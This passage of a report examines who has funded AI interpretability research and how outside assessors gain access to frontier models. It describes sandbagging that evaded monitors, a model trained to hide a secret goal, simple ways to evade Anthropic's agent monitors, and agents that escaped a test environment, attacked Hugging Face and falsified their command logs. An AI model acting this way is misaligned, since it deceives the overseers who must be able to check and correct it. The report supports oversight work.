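In summer 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint study of the method. Four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which Lin thinks would have taken one team longer. Competitors can evidently share the work of producing a public good when each of them needs the results.

### Free models and free lessons

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, and became a non-profit in early 2023. That year it released Pythia, a family of models built for research on how models learn. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with two versions of each. EleutherAI saved every model at 154 points during training and trained all sizes on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can find out when a circuit formed, or whether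 it formed at the same point in a larger model.

Stability AI donated the computing to train the Pythia models, and CoreWeave gave some for testing, according to the acknowledgements in *Pythia* (2023). British public money supported one of the researchers, and the acknowledgements list no AI safety donor. The smallest model had 526,447 downloads in one month, according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, though many were probably automated. The sparse autoencoder study by Cunningham and colleagues used two of the Pythia models.

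Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years so that Nora Belrose could research interpretability and hire others. EleutherAI's interpretability software includes a library for attribution graphs and another for training transcoders on modest hardware. Open Philanthropy's seven other known awards for interpretability research total $2.9 million, so the EleutherAI grant brings the sum to about $5.5 million. If the grant was already running in 2024, philanthropic spending that year was closer to $6.3 million than $5.6 million, and companies spent between five and six times as much.

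ARENA, the training course, depends more clearly on one donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $18,800 in February 2023, then $127,350 and $318,272. The next grant, in January 2025, was $1,037,061, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). These grants total about $1.5 million over two years. ARENA trains people for technical AI safety jobs in general, so only part of this money counts as funding for interpretability.

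ARENA's interpretability exercises, by Callum McDougall, are free online and use TransformerLens. In one, students reproduce Redwood's name-finding circuit. McDougall calls TransformerLens "invaluable" to the creation of ARENA, so money spent on the library also improved the course. As with Nanda's guides for beginners, a lab has little reason to pay for such exercises. But students have other sources of lessons. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education* records a $30,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for an online course, and researchers at companies have made free videos about attribution graphs.

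### What companies gave away

Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, along with some of the software behind it. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 probably cost a few million dollars to train, so a large foundation could have paid for the computing. The foundation would have had more trouble finding a grantee with the engineers to do the work.

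Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and focuses more on the chat versions. The team notes in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had by then moved away from basic research on such tools, and Google has no obligation to release a third set.

The largest contribution to open tools is the models themselves. Companies trained 37 of the 40 models that Neuronpedia lists, most of them at Google or Alibaba. The other three are a small Pythia model and two from Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle. Companies mostly release open-weight models to attract developers and put pressure on competitors, so interpretability researchers benefit from spending that had little to do with them. Philanthropists didn't need to pay for so many good models, and couldn't have afforded to.

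### Goodfire and the fully open Olmo models

Most companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check which examples led to a particular behaviour. Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started, publishes the data for its Olmo models, along with the training recipes, intermediate versions and tests. In 2026 Goodfire used these materials to study preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two responses.

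Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to predict from preference pairs alone which behaviours the training will strengthen. In the main example, preference training made Ai2's Olmo more capable in general, but also more willing to answer dangerous requests framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then tested changes meant to reduce the problem while keeping the gains. They also found that the model had become more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that people would be unlikely to test for.

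Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 published this remark to promote its models, so it may overstate how much they mattered. According to Antoine Buteau's *Post-Training Is Where Models Learn Bad Habits*, Goodfire ran most of its tests on one of Meta's Llama models, using Ai2's preference data, and used a large Olmo model as a further check. The data may therefore have been more useful to Goodfire than Ai2's models were.

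Other researchers have used Olmo for experiments that require public training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model a habit, such as bringing up Italian food. One mixes the habit into about 1.2 per cent of the original preference data, and the other trains it in afterwards. The choice strongly affects what interpretability methods find. The first method requires the original data and a copy of the model from before preference training, and Ai2 publishes both.

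So Goodfire, which has raised more than $200 million, relied on data from Ai2, a non-profit. Goodfire does pay for tools when nobody gives away what it needs. In February 2026, for example, it described its own system for recording activations from a model with a trillion weights. It could also have assembled its own preference data, but it would then have had to train a model on them to get anything comparable to Olmo. Ai2's support comes from outside AI safety philanthropy, so grants from AI safety donors are a poor measure of what philanthropy as a whole has done for interpretability.

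### Which tools would exist anyway

| Tool | Who paid to create it | Who has kept it going | Likely outcome without philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Probably Open Philanthropy, with a design from Anthropic | Small donations, perhaps volunteers | A similar library, but later |
| SAELens | Unclear, probably grants | Donors to Decode | A similar library at about the same time |
| Neuronpedia | Small grants and Lin, with data from OpenAI | Mainly safety donors, with some help from Anthropic | Separate demonstrations on companies' own sites |
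| circuit-tracer | Anthropic | Several organisations | Much the same library |
| Pythia | Stability AI and EleutherAI | Needs little upkeep | Much the same models |
| ARENA | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | A much smaller course, or none |
| Gemma Scope | Google | Google, with Neuronpedia as host | The same autoencoders, but harder to explore |
| Olmo | Ai2 | Ai2 | No close equivalent in sight |

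The two libraries are the easiest to replace. Universities have written their own, including Stanford's pyvene and a Fudan group's software for sparse autoencoders, both listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*. TransformerLens was still useful when it came out in late 2022, because many people were entering the field and had little else to use. Even if a university had produced a substitute within a year, newcomers would have spent that year writing their own software or studying something else.

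The case that AI safety donors made a project possible is strongest for ARENA and Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia, Lin's website, is useful largely because no lab owns it. Google or Anthropic could easily have afforded to build a similar site, but labs have little reason to host competitors' work or to trust a competitor with their own.

The upkeep of open tools strengthens the case that philanthropy mattered. After Google finished Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia's small team still had to upload pages and labels for more than 64 million features across ten models, according to Chanin and colleagues. Separate donations had earlier gone towards the computing for pages like these because, as Decode's application on Manifund explains, none of its other funding covered it. Google paid for the autoencoders, but a student who wants to look up one of their features without writing code will probably use a website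 that donors helped to keep open.

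## What government money has done for interpretability

Governments pay for research for reasons such as defence and the general health of science, which differ from those of safety donors and AI companies. The record of government funding gives some idea of how much money interpretability would have received without safety donors.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the American military's research agency, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). The programme began before nearly all the philanthropic spending on interpretability. Eleven teams built AI systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). If each team cost $1 million a year, which is only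 a guess, the four-year programme cost about $48 million. Even half of that would be more than Redwood Research had received by early 2023.

DARPA wanted to help the people who use AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to believe a program that has flagged a suspicious video, or a soldier sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Each team built a system for tasks like these and tested it on people under four conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. The teams measured how well people did the task, whether they could predict the system's behaviour, and whether they trusted it when they should.

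By July 2021 these studies had involved 12,700 participants, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. A team at Berkeley found that people trusted a self-driving car more when they could also give it advice in words.

These results are better evidence about people than about networks, because an explanation can be clear and reassuring without describing what the network computed. DARPA knowingly chose a different problem from reverse-engineering. Gunning and Aha point out that early AI programs could list every step of their reasoning, but these lists did not give users the explanations they needed.

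Some of the teams examined model internals. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, looked for how a network represented concepts that people had chosen, then added or removed each concept to see how the network's behaviour changed. Interpretability researchers now do much the same with language models. Class Central's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the outline of a talk on the programme, lists Network Dissection, a method that David Bau helped develop. The method labels a neuron by comparing the parts of an image that activate the neuron with the parts that people have marked as, say, a lamp. DARPA also paid for some of Bau's later work on ROME, so its money reached research on language models, whether or not through this programme.

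The timing made a larger effect unlikely. The teams started work in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, and they mostly studied images, video and autonomous agents. The programme had about a year left when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Some of the systems the teams chose were also poor subjects for study. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its work, concludes that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and could not usefully be explained.

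### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Bau leads the project, which lets researchers examine large models without owning the computers to run them. The NSF pays in stages, and HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, a copy of the award record, shows its commitments growing from $1.6 million to $6.2 million by October 2025. According to NDIF, the computing comes from Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois that the NSF also funds. The $9 million therefore leaves out part of the public contribution.

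A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far too much for an ordinary laptop. The activations a researcher wants are much smaller, about 16 kilobytes per word for a layer that represents each word with 8,192 numbers. It therefore makes sense to keep the model in one place and send only the experiment and its results back and forth. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents NNsight, a free library that does this.

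1. The researcher writes a short program on a laptop, naming a model, a prompt and the points inside the model to read or change.
2. NNsight holds off running these instructions and records them as an "intervention graph", which sets out the operations and which of them depend on which.
3. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already running for everyone to share.
4. NDIF runs the model on the prompt. At each point named in the graph, it copies or changes the activations as instructed, and then the model carries on from there.
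5. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to keep.

Without downloading a model, a researcher can test whether, say, its 30th layer holds information about where landmarks are. She gives the model a sentence about the Colosseum and saves that layer's activations for the name. She then runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replacing the layer's activations for the tower with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the saved activations contained either the Colosseum's location or enough about the building for later layers to work it out.

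NDIF works only with open-weight models, but it meets a need that companies have little reason to meet, since a lab gains almost nothing from running other companies' models for academics. The NSF paid for NDIF, although philanthropists could have afforded it. It cost less than half of what they gave Redwood.

Earlier philanthropic grants may have helped Bau's laboratory win the award. Open Philanthropy had funded the lab since 2022, so Bau could show the reviewers staff and results that the grants had supported. Sam Marks, whose position in the lab Open Philanthropy paid for, co-wrote the NNsight paper. But Bau could also cite ROME and Network Dissection, which predate those grants. The grants probably made a strong application somewhat stronger, though only the proposal and the reviewers' comments could show how much they mattered.

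### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government pays for interpretability through the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers, including a model transparency team led by Joseph Bloom, and funds outsiders through the Alignment Project. The institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it has "priority access to top models". Few university groups or non-profits can offer a researcher both a salary and that kind of access.

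The Alignment Project began in July 2025 as a £15 million fund for research on alignment, control and interpretability, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By the end of its first round, it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's staff.

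Much of this money was only partly public. The fund's backers include agencies of the British, Canadian and Australian governments, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and several smaller AI safety funds are also backers. The original call for applications didn't list OpenAI or Microsoft, so at least some backers joined after the fund opened. The institute doesn't say how much each backer gave, or how much went to interpretability. If interpretability received a fifth, that would be about £5.4 million, more than Open Philanthropy's known grants to Bau's laboratory and EleutherAI combined.

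It is therefore unclear who deserves credit for the fund's results. Anthropic's contribution may have let the government put in less, or the government's backing may have persuaded companies to pay for outside research they would otherwise have ignored.

The fund has also been hard to plan around. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* said researchers should expect applications to reopen that summer. The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

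### The American promise of July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "a technology development program led by DARPA" on interpretability, control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. Breaking Defense reported that the plan did so because engineers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also proposed giving researchers more access to companies' computing power and models.

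DARPA runs AI Forge with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that some problems important to national security are underfunded because solving them isn't immediately profitable. Philanthropists make a similar argument about safety. But eight frontier AI companies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026, and DARPA hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest in the same research. DARPA is therefore paying for work that companies consider useful but have not been willing to fund fully.

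Not all of this work is interpretability in the usual sense. Three of the five problems listed under interpretability plainly fit: predicting a model's behaviour from causes inside it, automating explanations, and tracing how an AI agent plans and acts. The fourth is to find the causes of failures "without access to model internals", and the fifth is to judge scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. In the second set of problems, published by November 2026, DARPA moved the scientific work to a separate category called AI assurance.

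DARPA launched the programme on 1 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan, and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 responded. In late August *About AI Forge*, a page run by the programme's software contractor, GovSignals, counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By late November GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* was advertising the second set of problems but named no winners from the first. DARPA may have chosen some without announcing them, but sixteen months after the plan there was no public sign that the programme had paid for any interpretability research.

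The money could become substantial. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026) gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million and also provided cloud computing and access to frontier models. If DARPA made five awards a year at that cap and a third of the money went to interpretability, the field would get $2.5 million a year, probably less than half of what philanthropists spent in 2024.

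The rules on who can apply matter more for the comparison with philanthropy. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit only one proposal per round. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident. Redwood, EleutherAI and Apollo Research could have taken part only as a university's partners, and Neel Nanda could not have applied as an independent researcher.

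### How the three sources compare

| | Governments | Philanthropists | Companies and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years from plan to start for Explainable AI; months for the Alignment Project | Usually months, with some very small grants to individuals | Fast once a company has decided to hire |
| Size | $9 million for NDIF; over £27 million from the Alignment Project's mixed funders, for all subjects | About $6 million in 2024 | About $35 million in 2024 |
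| Freedom of topic | Wide in ordinary university grants, narrow in military programmes | Wide within AI safety, subject to donors' tastes | Depends on the company's plans |
| Access to models | Open-weight models through NDIF; frontier models for the British institute and, if it delivers, AI Forge | Mostly open-weight models | The company's own unreleased models |

The British fund is the main exception to the idea that governments are slow. Within months of opening, it awarded more money than philanthropists spent on interpretability in several years, although much of it went to other subjects. Ordinary research grants are often slower, but they can let a professor pursue an idea for years, longer than a one-year DARPA project or a donor's six-month grant allows.

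### When public money could have taken over

Public money would have been least likely to replace philanthropy between 2021 and early 2024. DARPA's programme ended in the year Redwood opened, and the NSF did not announce NDIF until three years later. During that time, donors paid for the research on the name-finding circuit, much of the outside work on sparse autoencoders, and the early years of MATS. Professors could still apply for ordinary government grants, and some of Bau's work might have gone ahead that way. But many of the people donors supported had no university post and little or no published research, and government agencies rarely give money directly to such people.

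The case that philanthropy mattered to established university laboratories is weaker from 2024. The NSF's award to Northeastern was about five times as large as Open Philanthropy's known interpretability grants there. After the Alignment Project opened in 2025, researchers in many countries could also apply for up to £1 million per project, for at least one round. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding these laboratories then, the strongest would probably have found much of the money elsewhere.

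Without philanthropy, governments would have found it harder to fund training courses and the upkeep of free tools. AI Forge pays for research projects that have to demonstrate a result after twelve months, which suits neither beginners nor people who maintain a library for years. Public programmes have also benefited from donors' spending on people such as Bloom, who went through MATS, and Marks. Without that spending, governments would have had to find or train others.

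Governments had enough money to act sooner. If DARPA had followed Explainable AI in 2021 with a programme on the internals of language models, even one a quarter of the size could have paid for most of the interpretability research that donors funded at universities over the next few years. Instead, five years passed between the end of Explainable AI and the launch of AI Forge.

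## What outsiders can find without access to frontier models

More money from governments or philanthropists would not by itself have let outsiders examine companies' private models. Redwood had about $14 million for its own work, but it couldn't have studied GPT-3's activations unless OpenAI agreed. For most of the field's history, researchers who wanted to study the internals of a frontier model had to join the company that owned it. If access limited outside research more than money did, extra grants to outsiders would have added less research than one would expect from their size.

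### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches common ways of testing a model to the access each one needs. The table adapts that scheme to interpretability.

| What outsiders can get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text in and text out | Run standard tests, and write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour |
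| Probabilities of the next token | Search for such prompts faster, and measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to another |
| Activations | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, and, if they can also change the activations, test whether the model uses what they found |
| Weights | Compute gradients, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and split the weights into parts |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it |
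| Training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | Find out when a behaviour appeared, and whether it later disappeared from view |

Someone with a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. A program can use these to search for a harmful prompt instead of guessing. Someone with the weights can also record all the activations and probabilities, but may still lack the training data or checkpoints. A company can let outsiders run their own analyses on its computers without letting them copy the weights, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with open-weight models.

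Outsiders can learn from a model's text output alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because a model's answers are direct evidence of how that particular system behaves. Rare failures are hard to find this way. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a team that tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance. Skilled testers do better than random prompting, but they have to know roughly what they are looking for.

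Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, to show the advantage of seeing activations. An auditor might worry that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An auditor who sees only text can only compare answers and hope that the examples are typical. Access to activations lets the auditor train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can tell them apart, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

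That result would be reassuring but hard to get. If a user writes "I'm a conservative", a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode that somewhere, whether or not the model panders. To find out whether it does, the auditor would have to change those activations and see whether the answers changed too, which requires more access than reading the activations.

Checkpoints matter because training can remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training. Further training could teach a model to stop mentioning such thoughts, and someone who saw only the finished model would then have no reason to suspect them.

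### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic ran the closest thing to an experiment on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with it. Sam Marks had earlier held the grant-funded position in David Bau's laboratory.

The secret goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these programs, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all the flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers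 also trained it to hide the goal when people asked about it.

The teams had up to three days. Their access differed as follows.

| Teams | Weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | No | No | No | No |

The fastest team needed only 90 minutes. Two teams used autoencoders to look for features connected with the model's odd behaviour. A third team, which had no autoencoders, searched the training data, where it could trace a strange habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the documents that explained it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, which is usually all an outside auditor can do.

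The game shows that access can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability than it first appears. The fourth team lacked weights, training data and autoencoders, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. Another team won without autoencoders, which shows that they weren't necessary once people could search the data. The autoencoders may themselves have worked partly as a way of searching, because researchers usually find out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most, and those passages reveal the answer if they include the planted documents.

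The result would have been much clearer with two more teams, one with the weights and autoencoders but no training data, and the other with the training data but only the public interface. Each condition would also need several teams, because a difference in skill or luck between single teams can look like a difference in access.

The goal was also artificial, planted by Anthropic using documents that described it in plain English. If a goal develops by accident, the training data might never mention it. But a company that audits its own model has the training data, so the three successful teams had realistic access for insiders. The fourth team's task was also possible. Researchers who already knew the goal later got evidence of it from the model through text, for example by making it write the user's side of a conversation. Outsiders might have found this evidence with more time, so money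 for longer investigations can partly make up for poor access.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Outsiders who lack access to frontier models can study open-weight models instead. Language models are built in similar ways and trained on similar text, so what researchers learn from one should often hold for others. Much of the interpretability research that philanthropists paid for depends on this assumption.

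Methods tested on small open models have carried over well to frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia models in 2023, and within a year Anthropic and OpenAI had used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Attacks carry over too. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's weights to find harmful prompts, then tried the same prompts on the commercial models. Some mechanisms also appear in both kinds of model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B identifies Texas and then Austin, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, though Anthropic found this mechanism first and outsiders then looked for it in an open model.

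Other findings have not carried over so neatly. The small network in Neel Nanda's grokking study added numbers with sines and cosines. When Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it found that some features estimated the rough size of the total while others worked out the last digit. Finding a last digit is also addition that wraps round, at ten instead of 113, so the two mechanisms may be related. But the small network would have been a poor guide to the larger model. (It was also a toy trained for one task, and an open language model would probably have been a better guide.)

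Researchers have to train probes and find features separately for each model. A direction that represents deception in one of Meta's Llama models has no meaning in Claude, whose activations may not have the same number of dimensions. An outsider can publish a method for finding such a direction, but only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to Claude's activations, can use the method on Claude.

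Open models are least useful for questions about what one company did to one model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic accidentally based part of a model's reward on its written reasoning in 8 per cent of episodes in one training run. This could have taught the model to hide its reasoning. No study of Gemma or Qwen could have revealed the mistake or shown whether it did any harm. The auditing game posed a similar question, since teams had to find out what was wrong with a particular model.

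New behaviour may also appear later in open models. OpenAI found that its Astra model was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning. When told to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. If such abilities appear first in the most capable models, outsiders who depend on open weights can't study them until an open model has them too.

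Lack of access has limited the invention of methods less than it has limited checks on the models that matter most. Philanthropists who paid for methods could get good value from work on open models, but they could not find out whether Claude or GPT was safe through grants alone.

### How companies began to let outsiders in

Until 2026, companies mostly limited outside evaluators to sending messages to a model shortly before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, got more access in early 2026. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* let it test their best internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

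In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitors missed some agents altogether, and anyone could evade the monitors by changing one setting that labelled where the activity came from. METR said this would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. Simple tricks also worked reliably against the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the trick.

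In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood, who spent six days there reading about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had exchanged. The analysis relied heavily on AI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. Those credits helped the investigators get through the records, but they still could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

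The attack strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators continuous access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations and would benefit if companies granted this access, but it is right about the timing.

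In September, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, on a continuing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments, which included time to fix any problems before assessors made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

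### What OpenAI's four assessors may see and publish

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish | Its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions | Mainly grants in its early years; it now also offers a monitoring product |
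| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Investors and customers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions | Donations |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A few models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, after redactions | Non-profit; takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot |

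Among the assessors whose terms are known in detail, Apollo Research has the most people and time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

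Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and pays for computing, equipment and office space. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often the most capable, so the public could learn least about the models that are hardest to study from outside. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

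Goodfire, by contrast, reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. This could be the programme's most direct use of interpretability, and OpenAI's staff can act on a finding without waiting for a public report. But a company that reports mainly to its client has a weaker claim to be an independent check. Mowshowitz notes that, according to press reports, Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could be more valuable as a separate company. That is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire still has investors to satisfy and OpenAI could become a very large customer.

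The other three will work mainly with company records and text, such as transcripts and written reasoning. Text can mislead. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents learned to falsify the record of the commands they were running, and METR and Redwood found these techniques in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. Analysing a model's activations could in principle help catch this kind of deception, and OpenAI has brought Goodfire into the programme to do that.

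### The dispute over employee-level access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in depth.

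These restrictions matter because employees can tell an assessor what to look for. An assessor who sees only the official documents may never learn that a test was badly designed or that a monitor stopped working for a week. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may have been unusually willing to criticise it, but he also knew better than most what the investigators had needed.

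OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for caution, since assessors could overhear trade secrets and a stolen copy of a model's weights would be dangerous. But nuclear inspectors and bank examiners handle such problems with escorts, company-owned computers and rules about future employment, and Charnock and colleagues argue that AI companies could do the same.

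They recommend that assessors see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that a company have to give a reason for each refusal. They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's pilots fall short on most of these points, though its rule for Apollo, that OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, matches one of their recommendations.

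Anthropic's pledge sounds closer to their proposal because it is for a continuing arrangement. But the assessment it had hosted by September involved one person for three weeks, much less than Apollo will have at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the companies' promises may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings. That applies equally to Anthropic, and a fair comparison of the two companies would have to rest on signed terms and published reports, not on their chief executives' promises in September.

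### Did philanthropy make access more likely?

Groups that relied on donors were arguing for deeper access to models well before companies granted it. In a January 2024 paper, Casper and 20 co-authors made many of the arguments that companies accepted in 2026, including that outsiders could safely work on a company's premises. The co-authors included Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey of Apollo, which then relied mainly on grants, and David Bau, whose laboratory had grants from Open Philanthropy.

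There is little sign that these arguments were decisive. The companies made their promises more than two years later, after AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers and the public had noticed the danger. Altman made his promise only after Anthropic had made its own. That accident and Anthropic's example explain the timing much better than any grant does.

Philanthropy probably had more effect on which outsiders were ready to investigate once a company gave them access. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on ways of training models not to scheme against their developers, and METR had tested models for several companies. When OpenAI needed investigators in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood could send people who already understood AI agents. Without such groups, OpenAI would have needed to find a security firm that knew how models learn to cheat on tests. Charnock and colleagues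 say that few organisations are qualified for this work and that those few may have to take staff off other projects. Once outsiders have access, funding for staff again limits how much they can do.

Donors also let assessors refuse a company's money. Transluce can criticise OpenAI's tests without risking a fee, although OpenAI can still decline to invite it back. Goodfire can't easily offer the public the same assurance. The public may have less reason to trust a report that a company paid for, which is an argument for funding assessors even when the company would gladly pay them.

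For interpretability, donors have gained much less from the new access. OpenAI chose Goodfire, an investor-funded company, to look inside its models, while the non-profits are mostly examining behaviour and records. Philanthropists can take some indirect credit for Goodfire's work, because grants once supported some of its researchers, such as Sharkey. Transluce expects to do a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If that includes activations, Transluce will need enough interpretability researchers to study them, and donors are the most likely to pay for those researchers unless Transluce starts accepting OpenAI's money.

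## What companies study, compared with what philanthropy asked for

Philanthropic grants were less necessary if companies were already working on the same questions. Open Philanthropy set out its questions in a 2021 call for interpretability research and a $40 million call for AI safety research in 2025. Companies have since worked on most of them, though often in a different form.

### The 2021 call

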